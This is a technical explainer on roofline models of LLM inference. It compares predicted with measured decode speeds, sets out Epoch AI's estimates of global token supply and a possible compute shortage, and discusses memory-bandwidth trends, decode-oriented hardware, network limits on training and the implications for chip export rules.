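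If the Llama 3 70B example uses 2.4 µs and nothing else changes, the waiting on 64 chips falls from 4.5 to 0.8 ms and the speed rises from 194 to about 700 tokens per second. Real gains have been much smaller so far, partly because the example leaves out the time needed to start each multiplication. When Shen and colleagues tested their code in a common serving program, with contexts of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, the time between tokens fell by 7–13% on four chips and 9–11% on eight. These tests used few chips and long contexts, so reading memory presumably took up much of each step.

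### How close the estimates come

The roofline is quite accurate on a single small machine. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) reports tests on the DGX Spark, a desktop computer with a memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s. Decode steps of dense models took 1.12 to 1.27 times as long as the roofline's minimum for reading the parameters. Storing the parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 reduced the delay more than adding a second machine did.

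Large systems fall much further short of the roofline. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimates the world's capacity to produce tokens, compared a roofline-style model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, an open mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. The uncorrected model overestimated performance about fivefold on average. The paper then fitted three corrections to the model. The best fit assumed that the chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their memory bandwidth, and that every step includes a fixed delay of 5 ms.

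These corrections matter most when the batch is small. A full GB200 rack has a bandwidth of 576 TB/s and could in theory read Kimi's 500 GB of 4-bit parameters in 0.87 ms. At 30% efficiency this takes 2.9 ms, and the fixed delay brings the step to 7.9 ms, nine times the roofline estimate. At high throughput the error is smaller, and the corrections reduce Epoch AI's estimate for a full rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second, a factor of 1.6. This is probably because the rack processes new prompts while decoding, which makes it compute-bound, so the 65% figure has the largest effect.

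Epoch AI did not model communication between chips separately, so the 30% figure includes time spent on the network and does not measure the memory alone. Epoch AI also used one set of values for all hardware, and the runs with the highest throughput used systems much smaller than a full rack. The fit is therefore a better guide to typical installations than to what a well-tuned rack can do.

Other models have much smaller errors. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, add a delay for synchronization to the usual maximum of computing time and reading time, much as Erdil does. In the revised version, *LIMINAL* (2025), they report a mean absolute error of 7.6% against language models running on existing hardware. Because their model includes this delay, the 7.6% can't be taken as the error of an uncorrected roofline. The first version's predictions were further off.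 A single multiplication from Llama 3.1 405B took 736 µs on an H100 instead of the predicted 146 µs, a difference they attribute mostly to inefficient software. For three complete models, the predicted speeds were 1.6 to 2.3 times those from a detailed simulator of a commercial chip. The first version also assumed a delay of only 0.2 µs for groups of fewer than 16 chips, a seventh of the minimum that Shen and colleagues found for the GB200.

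Yao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KernelSight-LM*, describe a simulator that calculates the roofline time of each small program that runs on the chip, multiplies it by a learned factor to account for how far real programs fall short of the roofline, and adds the time for communication and the host processor's work. They trained it on three older Nvidia chips and tested it on the GB200. Using only the new chip's published specifications, it predicted the time per output token with a median error of 12.8%, which a short series of measurements on the chip reduced to 6.2%. Its predictions of the time to the first token were less accurate, with a median error of about 15% and errors above 80% for one request in a hundred. The worst cases were among prompts of around 20,000 tokens. *SynPerf* (2026), which also combines calculation with machine learning, reports an average error of 8.5% for complete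 inference across 11 types of chip. The roofline evidently captures most of the difference between chips, but an accurate forecast also needs measured data on software and overheads.

### Latency or bandwidth

Erdil says latency is the main obstacle to fast decoding at short contexts, whereas Epoch AI treats decode as limited by memory bandwidth. Both can be right, because Erdil is describing serial speed and Epoch AI is calculating the output of the whole machine, which determines cost. An operator who wants the highest serial speed adds chips until latency takes up much of each step. An operator who wants cheap tokens uses fewer chips per copy of the model and a larger batch, which spreads each fixed delay over more tokens.

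In results from Davies and colleagues for Llama 3.1 405B on 128 chips, each with a bandwidth of 4 TB/s, longer context reduces total output far more than it reduces the speed for a single user. A single user gets at most 776 tokens per second at a context of 4,000 tokens and 743 at 128,000, a loss of only 4%, because all 128 chips share the work of reading one KV cache. The highest total output, with as many users as the memory can hold, falls from 337,000 to 16,000 tokens per second, so each token costs about 21 times as much at the longer context.

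More memory bandwidth helps less when synchronization takes up much of the step. For the single user at the shorter context, synchronization takes 0.57 ms of a 1.29 ms step, even at an assumed time of only 1.5 µs per all-reduce, so doubling the bandwidth would shorten the step by 28%. When long contexts fill the memory, each step spends 24 ms reading all of it and the same 0.57 ms on synchronization, so doubling the bandwidth would nearly halve the cost of a token.

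## What the model implies for token supply, chips and scaling

In May 2026, Epoch AI used the roofline model to estimate how many tokens per second Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if all 3.4 million sold by the end of 2025 ran only Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, measured in FLOP/s. Like its predecessor K2.5, Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

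### From one rack to the world

The calculation starts with one GB200 rack, whose 72 chips together do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and read memory at 576 TB/s. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. For B users at once, the work takes these times in milliseconds:

| Phase | Arithmetic | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1.0 B | 0.9 + 0.0005 B |
| Decode, 1,000 steps | 0.5 B | 868 + 0.5 B |
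| Total | 1.5 B | 869 + 0.5 B |

The 868 ms is the time it takes to read 500 GB of parameters a thousand times. The 0.5 ms per user is the time it takes to read that user's KV cache, about 280 MB, the same number of times. Operators can add pieces of new prompts to the decode steps, a technique called chunked prefill, so that the arithmetic circuits process those prompts when they would otherwise be idle while memory is read. The whole job then takes as long as the total memory time or the total arithmetic time, whichever is larger. The two are equal at about 870 users, and beyond that the rack produces 1,000 tokens every 1.5 ms, or 667,000 per second. Epoch AI, which treats attention in more detail, gives 610,000 in one place and 640,000 in another. The article also gives two values for decode arithmetic, 0.3 and 0.5 ms per user. With the lower value, the two totals would be equal at about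 1,090 users.

The formula for the critical batch size gives about 9,800 for the same rack and model. It compares the time needed to read the parameters with the time needed for decode arithmetic on the active parameters, which is only 0.09 ms per user. In Epoch AI's example, the same circuits also process eight input tokens for every output token (prefill) and do the attention arithmetic. Without prefill, the rack would not become compute-bound at any batch size, because each additional user adds at least as much memory time as arithmetic time.

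With the efficiencies that Epoch AI fitted to real test runs (65% of the peak arithmetic rate and 30% of the bandwidth), the point where the two totals meet moves again, to about 4,500 users. A real rack therefore needs far more traffic than the ideal one to run efficiently. Under the same efficiencies, Epoch AI puts world output at 20 billion tokens per second for prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for 25,000 and 500 million for 128,000. Making prompts 16 times longer cuts output by a factor of 40, because each input token also has more earlier tokens to attend to.

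### Is a shortage near?

Epoch AI expects this supply to grow 3.4-fold a year. Google's token processing has been growing about tenfold a year, and the publication Exponential View estimates similar growth for all providers together. Epoch AI concludes that a "compute crunch" is likely near, especially for the long prompts of AI agents.

The current levels of supply and demand are less alarming than their growth rates. Exponential View's total of 5 billion tokens per second includes input tokens. With eight input tokens for each output token, about 560 million of those are output, compared with a supply of 20 billion. At the stated growth rates, demand would take more than three years to catch up with supply.

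The case for an earlier shortage depends on a separate estimate for programmers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and some of Apple's engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. If all of the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper figure is eight times what the chips could produce with prompts of 128,000 tokens. But Epoch AI derived the demand figures by assuming 25 input tokens per output token, and with prompts of 25,000 tokens the chips could produce 6 billion output tokens per second, which is more than the upper figure. At 128 input tokens per output token and the same average input price, the same usage and budgets would amount to between 30 million and 1.1 billion output tokens per second, the upper end of which is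 about twice what the chips could produce with the longer prompts.

Epoch AI names several other weaknesses in the estimate. Nobody outside the companies knows how large their models are, and Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, which would reduce supply. Companies also need some of the chips for training. But the estimate leaves out the other 60% of the world's computing power, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that these chips match or beat the GB300 on the cost of generating tokens.

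The treatment of agents may matter most. Epoch AI models each request as a single turn, so the chips process the whole prompt from the start. A coding agent resends its growing conversation each turn, but the operator can keep the KV cache between turns. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long conversations of this kind now dominate production traffic, and its benchmark for coding agents has a cache hit rate above 95%. If 95% of the input in Epoch AI's 8,000-token example came from a stored cache, arithmetic time per user would fall from 1.5 to about 0.55 ms, and the rack's maximum output would nearly triple.

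But operators need somewhere to keep those caches. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius, in which a server with eight B300 chips handled 512 coding sessions at a time. When the server could store caches only in HBM, 60% of its prefill work was recomputing text it had already processed. Adding shared flash storage raised its output 3.7-fold. WEKA sells such storage, but the calculation above makes a gain of this size plausible.

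Supply for agents has also grown faster than Epoch AI expected in May. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But agent capacity grew less than half as fast as the demand proxies, and in November Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand for chips as outstripping supply.

Prices since May are mixed evidence of a shortage. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. This is compatible with a shortage, because Epoch AI had predicted that large models would become more expensive while small ones improved quickly enough to serve most users. Anthropic's prices partly fit that prediction. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 60% more per token than Opus 4.8 did in May, though it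 may simply be a larger model, and Haiku 5.5 costs a fiftieth as much as Opus 4.8 did. Epoch AI also expected the shortage to be worst for long prompts, but Anthropic charges no extra for them on most of its models. Companies may ration access instead of raising prices, as Anthropic did when it reduced users' quotas at peak hours before Epoch AI published its estimate.

### Whether memory is falling behind

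Ma and Patterson expect arithmetic speed to keep growing faster than memory bandwidth, but Pope told Dwarkesh that the ratio between them had stayed "reasonably stable" from the A100 to the B100. According to Epoch AI, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year, faster than their computing power. These claims are easier to reconcile after accounting for how many bits each number uses.

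| Hardware | Number format | Peak FLOP per byte | Critical batch size, dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16-bit | 153 | 153 |
| H100 | 16-bit | 295 | 295 |
| H200 | 16-bit | 206 | 206 |
| GB200 rack | 4-bit | 1,250 | 312 |
| GB300 rack | 4-bit | 1,875 | 469 |

FLOP per byte rose eightfold from the A100 to the GB200, but the critical batch size only doubled, and nearly all of that increase came between the A100 and the H100. A 4-bit parameter takes up a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one, so the same bandwidth delivers four times as many parameters per second and can support four times as much arithmetic. Pope's claim therefore holds from the H100 to the GB200, but not from the A100 to the H100. It also fails for the GB300, which has 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than the GB200 but the same bandwidth. Using fewer bits per parameter can't hold down the critical batch size for much longer,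 since four bits can be halved only twice before reaching one.

Ma and Patterson's figures for the growing gap end in 2022 and cover 64-bit numbers, which language models do not need. Their table of memory generations shows how chip makers have kept up since then. The H100 has five stacks of HBM and the B100 has eight, each about 50% faster. The H200 has the same arithmetic circuits as the H100 but more and faster memory, so its ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth is 30% lower. The ratio is therefore partly a design choice, and chip makers have been willing to pay for more bandwidth.

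HBM bandwidth is getting more expensive. Ma and Patterson report that an HBM stack cost 1.35 times as much per unit of bandwidth in 2025 as in 2023, while the cost of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by more than half from 2022 to 2025. AI chips used over 90% of all HBM produced in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and HBM prices jumped in early 2026. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. Memory may therefore limit how many chips companies can build, even if each chip's ratio of compute to memory bandwidth stays the same.

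FLOP per byte also leaves out memory capacity, which can matter more than compute speed or memory bandwidth. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents an index that accounts for memory, the links between chips and FLOP/s. Nexithon Technologies reports that the index rates a GB300 at about 25 times an H100 for agent work. The GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit compute speed and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, so a single-chip roofline would predict a gain of about 2.5 times.

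Memory capacity probably explains much of the difference. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, and Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 GB of it. The rest has room for about 31 KV caches of 128,000 tokens each, or four per chip. A GB300 rack has room for about 4,500, or 62 per chip, so each read of the parameters can serve many more users. The GB300 can also do 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 cannot.

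Gains like this depend heavily on the chosen workload. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurement that its new Vera Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times the GB300 rack's throughput per megawatt on coding agents. By Pope's figures, a Rubin chip has the same memory capacity as a GB300 and 2.5 times the bandwidth. The 30-fold figure may come from a response speed at which the older rack can serve very few users.

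### Hardware designed for decode

Ma and Patterson argue that designers should stop adding arithmetic circuits for decode and work on memory and network delay instead. They propose four research directions.

One is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory the way HBM stacks ordinary memory. A stack would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for a stack of HBM4, and deliver the same 1.6 TB/s. Flash wears out with frequent writes, and each read takes microseconds to start, so Ma and Patterson would use it for model parameters and for collections of text that rarely change. The roofline also implies a limit on how much of that data each step can use. At 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed that Epoch AI assumes, a step lasts 29 ms, which is long enough for the chip to read only 47 GB from each stack. A large batch uses nearly all the experts in every step, so a model that filled the flash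 would be too slow for ordinary use. Flash is better suited to data that most steps don't need to read.

Two of the proposals bring arithmetic closer to memory. Processing-near-memory puts small processors on separate dies beside the memory and gives two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. Ma and Patterson prefer it to putting processors on the memory dies, which gives even more bandwidth but requires programmers to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB. The second proposal stacks processor and memory vertically. Placing the processor in the base of an HBM stack leaves bandwidth unchanged but cuts power by a factor of two to three, and custom designs could also raise bandwidth. Stacked chips are hard to cool, so designers may have to run the arithmetic circuits more slowly. This lowers the flat part of the roofline but doesn't slow decode as long as decode stays under the slanted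 part.

The last proposal is a network with less delay. Chips could be connected so that messages need fewer hops, and switches could add up partial results on the way. Ma and Patterson also suggest that a chip could use an earlier result when a message arrives late, if the quality of the answer doesn't suffer. Software can also remove some of the delay. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, which compiles all of decode into one continuously running program. TileRT gave each user up to 500 tokens per second from a 744-billion-parameter model on a single B200 server, about three times the speed of a GB300 rack with conventional software.

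Many operators already run prefill and decode on separate machines. If the machines are identical, the roofline model gives no reason to do this, because with chunked prefill, running the two jobs together never takes longer than running them one after the other. Operators separate the phases mainly because a long prompt can delay other users' answers. According to Nexithon Technologies, the developers of a system called TaiChi found that shared machines work better when the first token has to arrive quickly, and separate machines work better when the later tokens have to arrive quickly.

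Separating prefill from decode makes more sense when each runs on a different kind of machine. In Epoch AI's example, ten prompts processed together need 10 ms of arithmetic but less than 1 ms of reading from memory, so a prefill chip could manage with a tenth of the GB200's bandwidth and much cheaper memory. A decode chip needs the bandwidth but could manage with fewer arithmetic circuits. In January Ma and Patterson wrote that nobody had yet designed a graphics processor or TPU solely for language model inference. AI companies are now developing their own chips. OpenAI's Jalapeño, designed with Broadcom, draws 700 W, half as much as Nvidia's flagship. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports OpenAI's claim of up to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt.

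### Limits on training

Like prefill, training processes many tokens in parallel. The chips use each parameter many times per read from memory, so memory bandwidth is rarely the main limit, but the network between the chips can be. In the simplest arrangement, every chip has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. After each step, an all-reduce combines the parameter corrections from all the chips.

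Training takes about six operations per parameter and token. With t tokens per chip, the arithmetic takes 6Nt / P seconds. The all-reduce sends about 2vN bytes from each chip, where v is now the number of bytes per correction, and takes 2vN / W seconds on a network link of W bytes per second. The two times are equal at:

t = vP / (3W)

As with the critical batch size, the number of parameters cancels out. For an H100 with 16-bit numbers and a 50 GB/s link, t is about 13,000 tokens. A batch of 100 million tokens could keep about 7,500 chips busy, and additional chips would mostly wait for the network. Developers can use larger batches, but beyond some size the extra tokens in each step improve the model very little.

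Splitting each copy of the model over several chips raises the limit on how many chips a batch can occupy, because each chip then exchanges corrections for only its part of the model. The minimum of 13,000 tokens then applies to a whole group rather than to each chip. The same batch can occupy 60,000 chips in groups of eight, or about 540,000 in groups of 72, provided that the network inside each group is fast enough. Racks like the GB200 have therefore raised this limit considerably, but the fixed delays within each step remain and set a minimum time for a given number of training steps.

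### Export rules and chip counts

If a government limited another country's AI capacity by FLOP/s alone, it would treat the H200 and the H100 as equal, although the H200 can generate tokens 43% faster when memory-bound. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H200's memory bandwidth as 4.8 TB/s, against 3.35 TB/s for the H100. The United States' export rule of January 2026 caps H200 sales to China at half of the chip's cumulative US sales, according to Epoch AI's account of memory shipments.

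A manufacturer could get around a limit on FLOP/s by cutting a chip's arithmetic rate and keeping its memory. A chip with a seventh of the H100's arithmetic rate and the H200's bandwidth would have a ridge point of about 30 FLOP per byte. It would be poor at training and prefill, but for a single user it would decode a dense model 43% faster than an H100. At batch sizes above about 30, arithmetic would limit its speed, and its maximum output would be a seventh of the H100's. A limit on FLOP/s therefore restricts training and large-scale service more than it restricts fast answers for a few users or work with long contexts.

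Adding a limit on HBM bandwidth would close part of this gap. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that this limit would miss chips like Groq's, which have no HBM and move data from on-chip memory at 150 TB/s, about 19 times the bandwidth of a B200. Each of these chips holds little data, so a large model needs many of them. A rule covering both designs would have to count the bandwidth of whichever memory holds the model, and probably that memory's capacity too.
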